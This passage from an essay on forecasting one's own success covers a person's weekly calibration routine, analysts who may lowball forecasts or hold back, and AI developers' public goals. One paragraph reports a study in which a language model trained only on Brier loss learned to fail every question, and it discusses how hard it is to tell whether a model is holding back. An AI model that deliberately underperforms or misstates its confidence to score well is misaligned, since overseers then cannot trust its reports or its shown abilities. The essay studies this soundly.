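The weekly forecaster mentioned earlier has a routine that meets most of the conditions for an informative forecast. Every Monday the forecaster lists 20 to 50 tasks, quickly gives each one a probability for private use only, and hides the numbers until the week is over.

Besides checking each week's total, the forecaster sorts the latest 250 forecasts into ranges, such as 80–89%, and compares each range with how often the tasks in that range got done. The longer record is needed because a single week can be misleading. Someone who falls ill on Monday night, for example, may miss nearly everything on the list. The forecasting and checking take about ten minutes a week.

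After about a year and a half, the forecaster reported being well calibrated for weekly tasks and fairly well calibrated for quarterly goals. The forecaster had no data yet for yearly plans, which are harder to forecast because the forecaster's goals may change. This account comes from one person who recommends the method, and it doesn't include a comparison with weeks without forecasts.

The forecaster could test whether making forecasts changes what gets done by giving probabilities to a random half of each week's tasks. Hiding the numbers doesn't test this. With 40 tasks a week and about 80% of them getting done, a difference of more than five percentage points between the two halves would probably be detectable within half a year. If the two halves had the same completion rate, the forecasts would also be a good guide to what would have happened without them.

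Keeping a record doesn't always make people much better at forecasting. Brauer (2021), in *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, reports that members of a small research group recorded expected and actual completion times for 559 tasks over nine months. Their estimates improved only a little, and senior researchers were not much more accurate than junior ones. The group's estimates were worst for coding and writing. Estimating how long a task will take may be harder than predicting whether it will get done this week, and the weekly forecaster had a routine for correcting mistakes.

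A manager could still use a record like Brauer's to correct estimates that the researchers don't correct themselves. If coding tasks usually take twice as long as expected, he can double the next estimate. This stops working if the researchers find out and start halving their estimates, or if they slow down because they know he will allow the extra time.

### Poor self-knowledge or a deliberate low figure

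Suppose an analyst gives herself a 30% chance of finishing each task and finishes 80% of them. She may underrate herself, or she may have learned that her manager is pleased when she beats a low forecast. Another analyst also forecasts 30% and finishes 30%. She may be doing her best, or she may be stopping once she has matched her forecast.

The manager can learn more by changing what he rewards. For a few months, he could pay both analysts for accuracy and add a finishing bonus large enough to remove any reason to fail.

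| Before the change | After the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Says 30%, finishes 80% | Still says 30%, finishes 80% | She underrates herself |
| Says 30%, finishes 80% | Says 80%, finishes 80% | She was giving low figures on purpose |
| Says 30%, finishes 30% | Still says 30%, finishes 30% | She can't do more |
| Says 30%, finishes 30% | Says 80%, finishes 80% | She was holding back |

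The experiment with Korean characters used a similar method. Both groups of students had the same task, so the larger bias in one group had to come from the bonus.

A change in the analyst's behavior is stronger evidence than no change. If she expects her manager to use a good month to set harder targets later, she may keep saying 30% despite the bonus. A rise in her results doesn't prove that she was protecting her score either, because she may have thought the work wasn't worth the effort at her old pay.

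Researchers can make this comparison more cleanly with language models because they can train copies of the same model under different rewards. Tan and colleagues did this, and the copy they trained only on Brier loss learned to fail every time, while other copies learned to answer many of the same questions. If the first copy had forecast its own failures, the forecasts would have been accurate, but they would not have shown what the model could have learned to do.

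Damani and colleagues' results look more like poor self-knowledge. Their reward never favored a wrong answer, but their model's stated confidence was much less accurate on unfamiliar sets of questions than on the kind it was trained on. The model had no more to gain from misstating its confidence on the unfamiliar questions, so it was probably worse at judging its answers there.

Both teams knew exactly how they had rewarded their models. Someone who sees only a finished model's forecasts and answers can't make the same comparison. Even a developer who retrains a model and gets better answers can't be sure it was holding back before, because the extra training may have taught it something new. In both studies, the models gave their confidence along with an answer. This is more like a student estimating her mark at the end of an exam than the analyst's forecast on Monday, so the results are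 weak evidence of how well a model can predict its success at a long task it hasn't started.

### Companies that forecast their own progress

AI developers also announce goals for their own work, sometimes with dates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

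A goal like this is partly a prediction and partly a statement of intent. OpenAI decides how much money and staff time to spend on it. OpenAI also wrote the definition and measured the result, so it has more control over the outcome than an analyst whose manager can see whether the document has arrived.

If the measurements are sound, outsiders know that OpenAI has a system that meets its definition. They don't know when it would have had one without the public goal, which may have led staff to put off other work. They also can't tell how ambitious the goal was. A company that expects to finish in the spring can announce an autumn date, just as a factory manager who expects 100 tonnes can promise 90. But a company that wants to attract investors and staff may prefer an early date, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

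For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could make its forecast more informative by publishing its test well in advance and letting someone else run it. It could also state the probability that it will pass by March 2028, and how that probability would change with half the computing power. Outsiders could then judge how much of the forecast rests on what OpenAI believes it can do and how much on what it plans to spend.
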